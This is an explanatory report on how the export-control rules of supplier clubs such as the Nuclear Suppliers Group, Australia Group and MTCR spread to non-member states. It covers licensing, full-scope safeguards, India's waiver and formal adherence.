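# How the rules of exclusive nonproliferation clubs spread to nearly all states, and whether AI-biology safeguards could follow

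## What supplier clubs are and how a rule can spread beyond them

A supplier club is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common rules for which goods and technologies need a government's permission to be exported. Diplomats usually call it a "multilateral export control regime". There are four such clubs. The two oldest began after technology sold for civilian use had gone into weapons. All four cover dual-use items, which are goods or technologies with both civilian and weapons uses.

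None of the clubs rests on a treaty. *The export control regimes*, Bauer and Bromley's yearbook chapter on the events of 2014, describes the clubs as politically but not legally binding. Members agree on guidelines and then apply them through their own laws. They decide by consensus, so every member has a veto. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in June 2026 that Russia had recently used its veto to keep new items off the lists of three clubs. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* (2026) records that a growing number of states have responded by controlling, on their own authority, items that Russia blocked in one of those clubs, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

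| Club | Subject | Founded | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear material, equipment and technology; related dual-use items | 1975 | 48 (May 2026) |
| Australia Group | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 1985 | 42 states and the European Union (June 2026) |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and drones able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; related dual-use items | 1987 | 35 (end of 2018) |
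| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms; related dual-use items | 1996 | 42 (end of 2018) |

The 2026 figures are the clubs' own, from slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) and a chair's statement by the Australia Group (2026). The older figures come from the yearbook chapter for 2018, *The export control regimes*, by Maletta, Bauer and colleagues, which also dates the nuclear club to 1974 and the Wassenaar Arrangement to 1995. Founding years vary between sources because informal groups have no ratification date.

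A coalition practice is looser than a club. For example, any state can take part in the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003 by endorsing a non-binding statement on stopping and searching suspect cargoes, as the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* explains.

Most states have never belonged to any of the four clubs and had no say in their rules. Yet Bromley and Maletta describe the clubs' lists and guidelines as the main reference point for many non-members' export controls too.

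### One fermenter, from order to licence

Suppose a British company receives an order for a 50-litre fermenter from a yeast producer in a state outside the clubs. A fermenter is a closed vessel for growing micro-organisms, and the same machine can be used to make baker's yeast, vaccines or biological weapons.

The company starts with the control list, which sets out the goods, software and technology that may leave the country only with a licence. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) includes fermenters of 20 litres or more that can grow micro-organisms without letting aerosols escape, so it covers a vessel of this kind. The club's list has no legal force in Britain. British law requires the company to apply for a licence, and its dual-use entries derive from the clubs, as HM Government explains in its report on strategic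 export controls for 2025. The controls also cover know-how, so emailing design drawings for the vessel or explaining over the telephone how to build one is an export. They exclude basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain.

Licensing officers then check the end user. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), they weigh whether the stated use makes sense for this buyer, whether the distributor can produce an authenticated certificate naming the final user, and whether the buyer has been refused by another government or has diverted an earlier purchase. They must also be satisfied that the buyer does not intend to re-export the fermenter, or that the buyer's government would control the re-export under the same guidelines. Otherwise, they need an assurance that Britain can give or withhold consent before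 any re-export.

One item on that list is the extent and effectiveness of the recipient state's own export controls. This helps the rules spread because it gives a state that wants to import such equipment a reason to write its own controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group went further in 2005 and made effective export controls in the recipient state a criterion for supplying nuclear material, equipment and technology.

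Britain refuses the licence if it judges that the fermenter is going to a weapons programme or to terrorists, or that the risk of diversion is significant. The club does not vote on the decision. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not decide on licences collectively either, according to its description of itself, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. The group also claims there that its members have refused few parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. It gives no figures, and it is not a neutral source on its own record.

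If the buyer instead orders ten 15-litre fermenters, each falls below the threshold, so a control list alone would not stop the sale. For vessels this small, the Australia Group's experts propose only to warn industry, especially about bulk orders. A catch-all control tries to close this gap. If the government tells the company that unlisted goods may serve a weapons programme, the company needs a licence. If the company knows that they will, it must notify the government, which decides whether to require one. Both routes depend on the government or the company having information about the intended use, so a buyer who has a plausible story and is unknown to intelligence agencies may well get the fermenters.

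Finally, suppose that Britain refuses to license the 50-litre vessel and the buyer turns to a Japanese maker. Japan also belongs to the Australia Group, whose "no-undercut" policy commits it to consult Britain before licensing an essentially identical sale, for as long as the British refusal stands. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee. Despite the policy's name, Japan may still approve the sale after consulting Britain. The policy also does not cover refusals under a catch-all control. If Britain had used such a control to stop the ten small fermenters, a Japanese firm could ship ten of its own without any contact between the two governments. The Australia Group only encourages its members to share information about such cases.

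A club's rules don't bind manufacturers in states outside it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology, engaged a Malaysian company to make parts for uranium centrifuges. In *Resolution 1540* (Arms Control Association, 2006), Scott Jones names Malaysia's lack of an export control system as a key consideration in that choice. Members therefore have a clear reason to want outsiders to adopt their rules, but it is less obvious why outsiders would agree.

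### Why a state adopts a rule it did not write

Political scientists call it diffusion when one government's policy choice depends systematically on other governments' earlier choices. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett sorted the explanations into four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They were writing about the spread of markets and democracy, but the same mechanisms apply fairly well to export controls.

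Coercion includes both threats and conditions attached to something the weaker party needs. A condition of supply, which a buyer state must accept before a supplier will sell to it, counts as coercion, at least when the buyer has no other supplier. If coercion led states to adopt a rule, we would expect a documented demand that came before the law, adoption concentrated among states that depend on whoever made the demand, and some backsliding once the pressure lifts.

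Under competition, a government changes its policy without anyone demanding it, because its rivals have changed theirs and it fears losing trade or investment to them. Competition can discourage or encourage export controls. A lax state can take orders that a strict one refuses, and Jones found that heavily trade-dependent countries, in Asia for instance, saw controls as hostile to their development. But foreign suppliers may be more willing to sell advanced equipment to a state with respected controls. A sign of competition is that a state acts soon after its trade rivals do, and its own high-technology firms lobby for the law.

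Learning means that officials change their minds about what works after seeing what happened elsewhere. The clubs themselves have done this. In the early 1990s, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group saw evidence that a party to the NPT had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build listed ones, and in 1992 they agreed on a dual-use list. A state that learns should be able to cite such cases, and it should adapt the rule to its own trade and leave out parts that failed elsewhere.

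In emulation, a state adopts the rule without weighing its results, because respectable states have it or because experts present it as what a modern government does. If a rule spreads this way, we would expect states to copy close peers and to adopt lists that include many items they neither make nor trade.

Word-for-word copying is weaker evidence for emulation than it looks. The Nuclear Suppliers Group recommends its guidelines to outsiders as a tested model for meeting a legal duty that the United Nations Security Council placed on all states in 2004, and a small ministry may copy the text simply because copying is easy. Exporters and customs officers also prefer identical lists. A copied list could result from any of the four mechanisms. The order in which states adopt is better evidence, since dependent states should move first under coercion and rivals under competition. The best test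 is what states do after an outside payment or threat stops. States also sometimes react separately to the same shock, in which case nothing has diffused.

These mechanisms explain little about how fast a rule spreads. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), proposed that a norm, a shared standard of proper conduct, goes through three stages. In the first, a few committed advocates persuade a few governments, one at a time. The second begins at a tipping point, after which states adopt the norm quickly, often without domestic pressure, because they care about their reputation and want to belong. In the third, officials stop arguing about the norm and follow it out of habit and professional training. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that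 some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them.

The threshold of a third of the United Nations' 193 members is 65 states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the largest of the clubs, has 48 members, so no club has reached the threshold by membership. The Proliferation Security Initiative, a coalition, has passed it, growing from 11 founders to 116 endorsing states by the count of AIDN, an Australian defence-industry network. Whether export controls have "tipped" depends on what counts as adoption. The qualification about critical states is probably more important here than the fraction, because ten countries that make centrifuge parts, or whose ports handle them, matter more to this norm than fifty that do neither.

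### Four levels of spread

Adoption can mean at least four things, and they come apart in practice.

Endorsement is the lightest form of acceptance. A government publicly approves of the rule by voting for it, speaking in favor of it, or adding its name to a non-binding text. This requires little of the government, and it tends to last. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) still included Afghanistan in November 2024, three years after the Taliban took Kabul.

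Formal adherence is a written declaration to a particular club that the state will follow its guidelines. Members make that commitment when they join. A non-member that makes it is called an adherent and gains no vote. For the nuclear club, the adherent writes to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and nobody in the club verifies the claim. Under a policy that the Missile Technology Control Regime adopted in 2014, adherents commit to controlling every item on its list, including items that members add later, and adherence does not count as a step towards membership. Few states have found these terms attractive. Maletta and colleagues counted three such adherents at the end of 2018: Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. The Australia Group (2025) welcomed a new adherent, Albania, in its anniversary statement of July 2025.

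At the third level, national law, the state has a control list, penalties and a statute that requires licences. Even club members have to update their national controls each time a club's list changes. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security added items to its regulations in 2020, after an Australia Group decision, it noted that the items would be controlled multilaterally only once the individual participants had made the change in their own countries.

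The fourth is enforcement, which requires licensing officers who sometimes refuse licenses, customs officers who can recognize a listed fermenter, and prosecutors willing to bring a case. Enforcement is the hardest to measure because governments do not publish much of the evidence.

The drop from endorsing a rule to passing a law, and from passing a law to enforcing it, can be steep, mainly because each step takes a different kind of effort. An endorsement takes a signature. A law takes parliamentary time and some expertise, once, with occasional updates. Enforcement requires salaries every year and burdens the country's own exporters, while most of the benefit of preventing a weapon from being built goes to other people. Foreign governments can also see a vote or a statute far more easily than they can see whether a licensing office is staffed. Vague wording helps to hide the difference.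 The Security Council's 2004 resolution required every state to have "appropriate effective" controls but did not define them. Two years later, Jones reports, 62 of the 191 members of the United Nations had yet to submit a first report on what they had done, and Yemen's report was five lines long. A missing report does not prove that a state has no law, but it gives some reason to doubt that the state is enforcing one.

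States also do not move through these levels in order. Many non-members use the clubs' lists in their own controls, yet the missile club had three adherents, so formal adherence can be less common than using the lists in national law. The reason is probably political. A government concedes nothing by copying a list, and it can tell its public that the Security Council requires controls anyway. If it formally adheres, however, it accepts the authority of a group in which it has no voice, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges that outsiders resent requirements written without them.

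A near-universal norm is a rule that most states say they accept and have written into law, whether or not they enforce it well. Paper adoption means that a state has the law but lacks the staff, licensing or prosecutions to make it work. Going years without refusing a license or prosecuting anyone may be a sign of paper adoption, but the same will be true of a country that makes and ships little worth controlling.

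## Supplier states form clubs, and one of their rules enters the nuclear treaty, 1971–1995

The first nuclear suppliers to publish common export rules were trying to fix a gap in the NPT. The treaty, in force since March 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III(2), no party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless the material is under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. The treaty does not define that equipment, so a manufacturer could not tell from the text whether a particular pump counted. A government that read the clause strictly could lose orders to one that read it loosely.

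Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on how to interpret the nuclear treaty. According to the Zangger Committee's own history, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, they aimed to define the equipment covered and set export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition". They produced two memoranda, one covering nuclear material (uranium, thorium and plutonium) and the other listing equipment, such as reactors and plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel to separate its plutonium. Exporting anything on the list "triggers" a demand for safeguards, so people called it the trigger list.

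For buyers outside the NPT, the committee set three conditions. The buyer must not divert the material to nuclear explosives. The IAEA must safeguard the supplied material, or the material that passes through the supplied equipment. The buyer may re-export to another state outside the treaty only if that state also accepts safeguards.

The members exchanged diplomatic notes in which each declared that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law. All but three also sent identical letters to the head of the IAEA, who published them in September 1974. By the committee's own account, the arrangement has "no status in international law", but any exporter could now read the text and copy it. In 1975 the NPT's first review conference noted the suppliers' requirements without naming the committee. In 1990 a committee of the fourth review conference named the Zangger Committee and urged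 all states to adopt its requirements. The Zangger Committee now has 39 members and still does little beyond interpreting that one clause, which is why it does not count among the four clubs.

### India's test and the London guidelines

In May 1974, before the trigger list had appeared, India exploded a nuclear device and called the test a peaceful explosion. India had never joined the NPT, and it had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began to meet in London. France was a major supplier but had no seat on the Zangger Committee because it had not joined the NPT. The London group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, did not require its members to be parties to the treaty.

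On 11 January 1978 fifteen governments sent the group's guidelines to the IAEA, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) reproduces their letters. The guidelines applied to sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it belonged to the NPT. Buyers had to rule out "any nuclear explosive device", so they could no longer justify a test by calling it peaceful. The guidelines also covered know-how. If a buyer used imported enrichment technology to build a second plant of the same type, that plant also had to be under safeguards, and the buyer needed the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 per cent.

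In their letters, the governments said they wanted to take safeguards out of commercial competition and hoped others would base their export policies on the same documents. Among the fifteen, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each wrote that they could not yet fully apply the principles on technology because they lacked the necessary laws.

The group then stopped meeting for thirteen years, but governments continued to adopt its guidelines. Australia wrote to the IAEA in March 1978 and Finland in 1980. Dedik, of the US Department of Energy, counted 26 adherents when the suppliers met again in The Hague in April 1991, a term that then covered all governments that had accepted the guidelines, including the founders. Most of the newcomers listed in VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* were European. That is consistent with states emulating close peers, though states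 that trade heavily with one another also have a practical reason to want the same rules.

### Three more clubs

The other clubs also began with a scandal followed by an informal list. During the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88, United Nations investigators looking into reports of chemical weapons use found that some of the precursor chemicals and equipment had come from Western companies. Fifteen states responded in 1985 by forming the Australia Group (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Its controls at first covered only chemical weapons and the chemicals used to make them. Late in the decade, the press and governments learned that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and members tightened their controls considerably. In 1991 they extended them to cover biological weapons.

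The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had restricted sales to the communist bloc during the Cold War, and admitted Russia and other former targets of those restrictions.

### How full-scope safeguards became a condition of supply

One rule of the nuclear club spread further than the rest in these years. The 1978 guidelines said that "Suppliers should transfer trigger list items only when covered by IAEA safeguards." This left a large gap, because a state could import a reactor, let inspectors into it, and still run its own weapons plant that no inspector saw. Full-scope safeguards close the gap, at least on paper, because they cover all the nuclear material in a state, wherever it came from.

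Several suppliers already wanted this in 1978. On the day they accepted the guidelines, Poland and Czechoslovakia told the IAEA that they would sell only where "the whole nuclear activity of a recipient country" was under safeguards. The Soviet Union said it would keep pressing the other suppliers to agree. The United States put a similar condition into law later that year. But any supplier that insisted on it alone risked losing orders to competitors, and the group did not adopt it until 1992.

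The next push came at the treaty's 1990 review conference, which was open to all parties. Its committee on Article III recommended that suppliers require non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on "all their current and future nuclear activities". The conference ended without a final declaration, so the recommendation carried only the committee's authority. Still, it complicates the idea that the rule spread outwards from the club, because a body that included buyers had asked for the rule before the club agreed to it.

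In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Iraq was a party to the NPT and already had full-scope safeguards, so the discovery did not prove the need for them. A speaker at a Nuclear Suppliers Group seminar (1999) said that treaty membership and full-scope safeguards had created a presumption that a programme was peaceful, and that Iraq showed this presumption could be false. The discovery did support controls on dual-use goods, which the club adopted at the same time as the full-scope rule, and a stronger kind of inspection, the Additional Protocol of 1997. Its effect on the full-scope rule was probably political. Supplier governments had just learned what their own companies had sold, and they would have found it hard to defend accepting only partial safeguards.

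The timing fits that reading. In October 1991 the United Kingdom, France, Belgium and the Netherlands told a suppliers' working group that they had adopted the full-scope condition, and Italy said it would follow. They kept an exception for cases where the safety of a plant or human life was at risk. Germany, with Australia's support, proposed writing the condition into the guidelines, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office file.

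In Warsaw on 3 April 1992, all 27 participating states agreed to the policy set out in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). Suppliers should not authorise a transfer of trigger-list items unless the buyer has brought into force an IAEA safeguards agreement covering "all source and special fissionable material in its current and future peaceful nuclear activities". The only exception is for transfers essential to the safe operation of existing safeguarded facilities. The policy also "does not apply to existing agreements and contracts", a clause that mattered a good deal later. The suppliers appealed to every other exporter to adopt the same policy, and at Lucerne in 1993 they endorsed the matching amendment to the guidelines.

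Two years later, in May 1995, the NPT's parties endorsed the rule in Decision 2, a set of principles and objectives. Under paragraph 12, suppliers should make two things "a necessary precondition" of any new deal with a non-nuclear-weapon state: full-scope safeguards, and "internationally legally binding commitments" never to acquire nuclear explosives. This went further than the Warsaw text, which had not required a separate binding promise from the buyer. But the parties only stated what suppliers "should" do, in a conference decision, and did not amend the treaty.

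### Why states outside the club agreed

In about three years, the more than 170 parties to the NPT had endorsed a rule shared by 27 exporters, mainly because it required nothing new of most of them. Since 1970 the treaty had obliged its non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, so parties such as Indonesia and Nigeria already met the new condition. The rule also removed an advantage that states outside the treaty had held, since a state that refused to join could previously import a reactor and accept less inspection than a state that had joined.

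In return, the parties got paragraph 17 of the same decision, which calls for openness about export controls through dialogue with all interested parties to the treaty. The decision was part of the package under which the conference extended the NPT indefinitely. Most suppliers badly wanted the extension, so they had reason to accept language that buyers liked.

The mechanisms of diffusion fit this episode poorly, because most of the states that endorsed the rule were approving a burden on somebody else. For the few states that had stayed outside the NPT, the rule was coercion, since they had to accept inspection of all their nuclear material or stop buying. It is less clear whether the rule changed their behaviour. Argentina and Brazil, long the main holdouts in Latin America, agreed to safeguards on all their nuclear material in December 1991. That was four months before the club adopted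 its common rule at Warsaw, so the rule cannot have caused them to sign, although pressure from individual suppliers may have contributed. The agreement took effect only in 1994, so the rule may have helped to get it ratified. India, Israel and Pakistan did not agree to inspection of all their nuclear material.

### The cartel objection

States could endorse this one condition without accepting the clubs. Article IV of the NPT gives all parties an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Many developing states, chiefly in the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of states that belong to no great-power bloc, hold that supplier controls break this promise. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that critics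 among them see the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a "cartel" that keeps technology from them.

Critics of the clubs make two complaints, which need different answers. The first is that controls deny or delay goods that a country needs for power stations, hospitals or farming. The second is that exporters write the guidelines in private, whereas non-aligned states want universal agreements that everyone negotiates. These states argue that the NPT requires full-scope safeguards and nothing further, so suppliers have no right to demand the Additional Protocol as well. Requiring full-scope safeguards began as an extra demand by a few exporters, but the clubs' critics now treat it as the most that exporters may ask.

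The suppliers reply that Article III(2) forbids unsafeguarded exports, so a party that controls its exports is doing what the treaty requires. The United States has argued that Article IV creates no unconditional right to any particular item, and that a supplier may first judge whether a sale serves the treaty's non-proliferation aims. The club adds that predictable conditions make governments more willing to sell, and that most of its members import nuclear goods themselves and must give the same assurances as other importers.

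On substance, the suppliers have some evidence, though it is weaker than they suggest. In 2022, European Union members refused 813 licences for dual-use goods of all kinds, worth 0.04 per cent of the value of the Union's goods exports to the rest of the world. But that total includes ordinary goods such as cars and food, so almost any level of refusal would look small beside it, and the figure leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. Maletta and colleagues also cite several studies of why civil nuclear power programmes succeed or fail. The main factors in these studies tend to be domestic politics and economics, along with shocks such as reactor accidents, and export controls get little mention. The studies are better evidence than the refusal figures because they are based on what countries managed to build.

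The complaint about procedure has received a weaker response. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has held seminars, opened a website and published its lists, but none of this gives non-members a say in future rules. China, itself a member, has since taken the complaint to the United Nations General Assembly.

### India's waiver and Pakistan's reactors

The rule's hardest test was India, whose nuclear explosion had led to the club's creation. In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would seek civil nuclear cooperation. India had nuclear weapons and military plants closed to inspectors, so the 1992 condition ruled out most new sales to it. India could not avoid the condition by claiming the status of a nuclear-weapon state, because the NPT gives that status only to states that had tested before 1967. In September 2008 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus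 to make an exception for India.

The waiver permits sales of trigger-list and dual-use items to India for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. In return, the members noted, India had begun to separate its civil plants from its military ones and had concluded a safeguards agreement for the civil plants. It had also promised to sign an Additional Protocol, follow the club's guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of material for weapons. Members report to one another on the transfers they approve.

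Defenders of the waiver can fairly say that it brought more of India's reactors under inspection and drew a major nuclear state towards the club's export rules. But it contradicts both requirements of paragraph 12, because India has neither full-scope safeguards nor a binding commitment to do without nuclear weapons. A few dozen exporters could set aside a condition that the parties to the NPT had endorsed, without asking those parties. The members also wrote the exception for one named country instead of setting criteria that any state might try to meet. Pakistan has long complained that India gets special treatment, and it seems right on this point.

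At their next review conference, in 2010, the NPT's parties recalled the 1995 decision. But when they addressed safeguards as a factor in supply, they only encouraged exporters to "consider" whether a buyer had brought its safeguards obligations into force. This is much softer than a "necessary precondition", and the waiver may be part of the reason.

Pakistan got reactors from China without a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China was already helping Pakistan build a power station at Chashma when China joined the group in 2004, and the Warsaw exemption for existing contracts covered that work. China later supplied two more reactors at Chashma, and then two much larger ones near Karachi. It said its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered the additional Chashma units. American officials said in 2010 that such a sale needed the group's consent, but China never asked for it, and the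 group could not overrule a member because it decides by consensus.

Both exceptions still require inspections. The IAEA safeguards the Chinese-built power reactors in Pakistan and the plants India has declared civil, but it has no access to either country's military facilities. The terms of supply for these two buyers are now close to those of 1978.

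## Non-members declare that they will follow the guidelines, 1990–2026

A condition of supply influences states that want to buy, but it doesn't stop firms outside the clubs from selling. In November 1990 the US Congress passed a law aimed at such firms. Earlier American laws had cut off foreign aid to countries engaged in certain nuclear activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010), Congress had not set explicit rules for trade sanctions over missiles before the 1990 law.

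The law is now in the U.S. Code as *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*. The President must penalise a foreign firm if he determines that it knowingly traded items on the control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and that the trade contributed to missiles in a country that is "not an MTCR adherent". The penalty depends on the item's category, and *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) describes the categories in detail. Category I covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, as well as their main subsystems, such as engines and guidance systems, and the plants that make them. Category II covers less capable systems and many dual-use goods, including propellants, navigation instruments and test equipment.

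A firm might ship Category II navigation instruments to a foreign programme building a Category I missile, when neither its own country nor the buyer's counts as an adherent. The US government must then deny the firm missile-related contracts, and licences to send it American missile technology, for two years. If the firm had shipped a complete Category I guidance system, it would lose all US government contracts and all licences for American arms for at least two years. If the shipment contributed substantially to the missile, the United States must also ban imports of the firm's products for at least two years. The import ban is probably the most serious penalty for an electronics maker with civilian customers in America.

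If the seller's country does count as an adherent and its government licensed the same shipment, the firm faces no sanctions unless it got the licence by fraud. A firm that shipped without a licence can still escape sanctions if its own government takes enforcement action and the President certifies to Congress that the action was comprehensive and satisfied the United States. The exemption also applies if only the buyer's country is an adherent, so a state with its own rocket programme can protect its foreign suppliers by qualifying as an adherent.

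The U.S. Code defines an adherent as a member of the club, or a country that controls the listed items under "an international understanding to which the United States is a party". American officials therefore decide which non-members count, and a state cannot qualify just by announcing that it follows the guidelines. In 1999 Congress narrowed adherents' exemption from sanctions. Under an understanding reached from 2000 onwards, a non-member must either agree specifically not to supply missile programmes in non-adherent countries, or accept that the United States may still sanction its firms even though it counts as an adherent.

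China, Israel, Russia and South Africa all pledged to follow the missile guidelines in the early 1990s. The United States has imposed missile sanctions on China, which agreed in 1992 to adhere, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017). The timing is consistent with coercion, but it is weak evidence that coercion explains all four pledges. Russia and South Africa became full members in 1995, and they may have wanted membership more than they feared sanctions. Other governments had their own reasons to tighten controls, having just learned that Argentina's Condor II missile programme had bought technology from several Western states.

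### What an adherent promises

Early pledges to the missile club followed no common procedure. The MTCR's *Public Statement from the Plenary Meeting of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2014) announced one that its members had agreed on that year, and the Australia Group introduced its own the same year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Adherence* page gives its terms for adherence. A government can adhere to any of the three clubs' guidelines without anyone's permission.

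| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state writes to | The head of the IAEA, for publication | The French foreign ministry, as the club's point of contact | The Australian chair |
| It promises to | Act in accordance with the guidelines | Control every listed item according to the guidelines | Control every listed item according to the guidelines |
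| Later list changes | Not specified, but the club is open to informing adherents of them | Included in the promise | Included in the promise |
| Checks by members | None | No approval needed | None |
| The state gains | No rights or privileges, but members consider prior adherence when it applies to join | Briefings on list changes, some presentations on enforcement, meetings with the chair | Briefings on list changes, invitations to outreach events, help with implementation |

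Membership is much harder to get than adherent status. A candidate for the Australia Group must make, export or tranship listed items, submit detailed information on its laws, and satisfy every existing member, according to the Australia Group's *Membership*. An adherent sends a letter, though promising to follow future lists is a lot to ask of a government that has no vote on them. Adherents to the missile club can at least propose changes. That club also welcomes states that apply only some of its rules, but it does not list them as adherents.

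Non-members that declare they will follow the guidelines receive modest benefits. In December 2016 the missile club's chair met representatives of Estonia and Latvia in Vienna, alongside a Wassenaar Arrangement meeting, as Murphy (2017) reported on the club's website. He told them about the latest plenary and gave them some presentations on enforcement and the current control list, which was already public.

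### Thirteen declarations

Few non-member governments have declared that they will follow the clubs' guidelines. The table shows the adherents that each club lists; the Australia Group's list is as of June 2026.

| Club | Adherents | Members | Members and adherents | Share of 193 UN members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Israel (2004); India, Pakistan, Namibia (2016); Jordan (2017); United Arab Emirates (2022) | 48 | 54 | 28% |
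| Missile Technology Control Regime | Estonia, Latvia (2014–15); Kazakhstan (2018–19); Cyprus (after 2022's plenary) | 35 | 39 | 20% |
| Australia Group | Kazakhstan (2015); Albania, Montenegro (2025) | 42 | 45 | 23% |

The Australia Group's figure leaves out the European Union, which is a member but not a state. Cyprus is missing from the MTCR's *Message on the Occasion of the 35th Anniversary*, which the members adopted in 2022, but appears in the current list on the MTCR's *Membership* page.

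Brockmann and colleagues name China, Iraq, Israel, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia among the states that declared adherence to the missile club's guidelines before 2014 and never used the formal procedure. Adding these six raises the club's total to 45 states, or 23 per cent. Even with its adherents, the nuclear club is eleven states short of Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of 65. The totals for different clubs also overlap heavily. Kazakhstan appears twice in the table, so the thirteen declarations come from twelve states, and only seven of those belong to no club: Albania, Israel, Jordan, Montenegro, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. If nearly all states now have the clubs' rules in their law, most of them adopted the rules without formally joining a club or declaring adherence.

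### India and Pakistan

India declared on 9 May 2016 that it would follow the nuclear guidelines, and Pakistan did the same on 18 May. Both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group that month. India had already promised to follow the guidelines in return for its 2008 waiver, so the new declaration probably changed little about how it licensed exports. But it satisfied one of the factors members weigh when they consider an applicant. Pakistan had long objected to India's special treatment, so it had an obvious reason not to let India apply alone.

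Neither India nor Pakistan was admitted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also considers whether an applicant belongs to the NPT or an equivalent treaty. China insisted on NPT membership, which both countries reject. Ten years later, both are still on the list of adherents. They may believe what they declared, but keeping a declaration takes little effort and withdrawing it would damage any future application.

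India has joined three other clubs: the missile club in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. None of them makes NPT membership a condition. The Australia Group does require its members to belong to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, and India belongs to both. Brockmann and colleagues cite the missile club's rejection of India in 2015 when they note that bilateral disputes and unrelated bargains have influenced admissions. No state other than India has joined the missile club since 2004.

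The MTCR explicitly gives members, including India, no right to obtain technology from one another, although exporting governments do take membership into account when they assess a licence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) suggests that India may have wanted membership to make its own long-range missiles look more legitimate. India can now also veto Pakistan's entry to three clubs.

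Pakistan has not adhered to the missile guidelines, even though the club's chairs made five publicly reported visits there between 2012 and 2022. Over the same decade the chairs reported 26 visits to 14 states, and only one of the 14, Kazakhstan, is now a formal adherent. The visits seem to have produced very few declarations, though they may have improved some national laws.

The missile club's four adherents all tried to become members, and adherence was the option left when they could not join. Nine members of the European Union are outside the club, and Brockmann and colleagues report that at least nine have applied, so Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia must be among the applicants. Russia has refused to approve applicants from the European Union or NATO since Bulgaria's admission in 2004, and Türkiye has separately blocked Cyprus for many years. Russia supported Kazakhstan, but the United States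 and others opposed its admission, citing weaknesses in its missile export controls.

### Why so few states adhere

Brockmann and colleagues at SIPRI attribute much of the reluctance to status. They found that governments may see adherence to the missile club as "second class membership" and fear that an adherent will never become a full member. That fear has been justified so far, since no state that used the formal procedure of the missile club or the Australia Group has since joined that club. India joined both without using either procedure.

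In his paper on the Australia Group, Brockmann adds that governments can see adherence as a needless limit on their freedom to act. Some officials also told him and his colleagues that their countries already regulate dangerous pathogens and control trade in the chemicals listed in the chemical weapons treaty. They considered this enough to meet their obligations and saw little or no benefit in the group's guidelines.

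The clubs have not advertised the arrangement well either. While helping non-member states build export controls, Brockmann and colleagues met many officials who did not know that adhering to the missile club's guidelines brought any benefits. The club set up its adherence procedure without a strategy for using it, so what adherents receive depends on who holds the yearly chairmanship. In 2018–19 nobody volunteered to chair the club, and no outreach visits took place.

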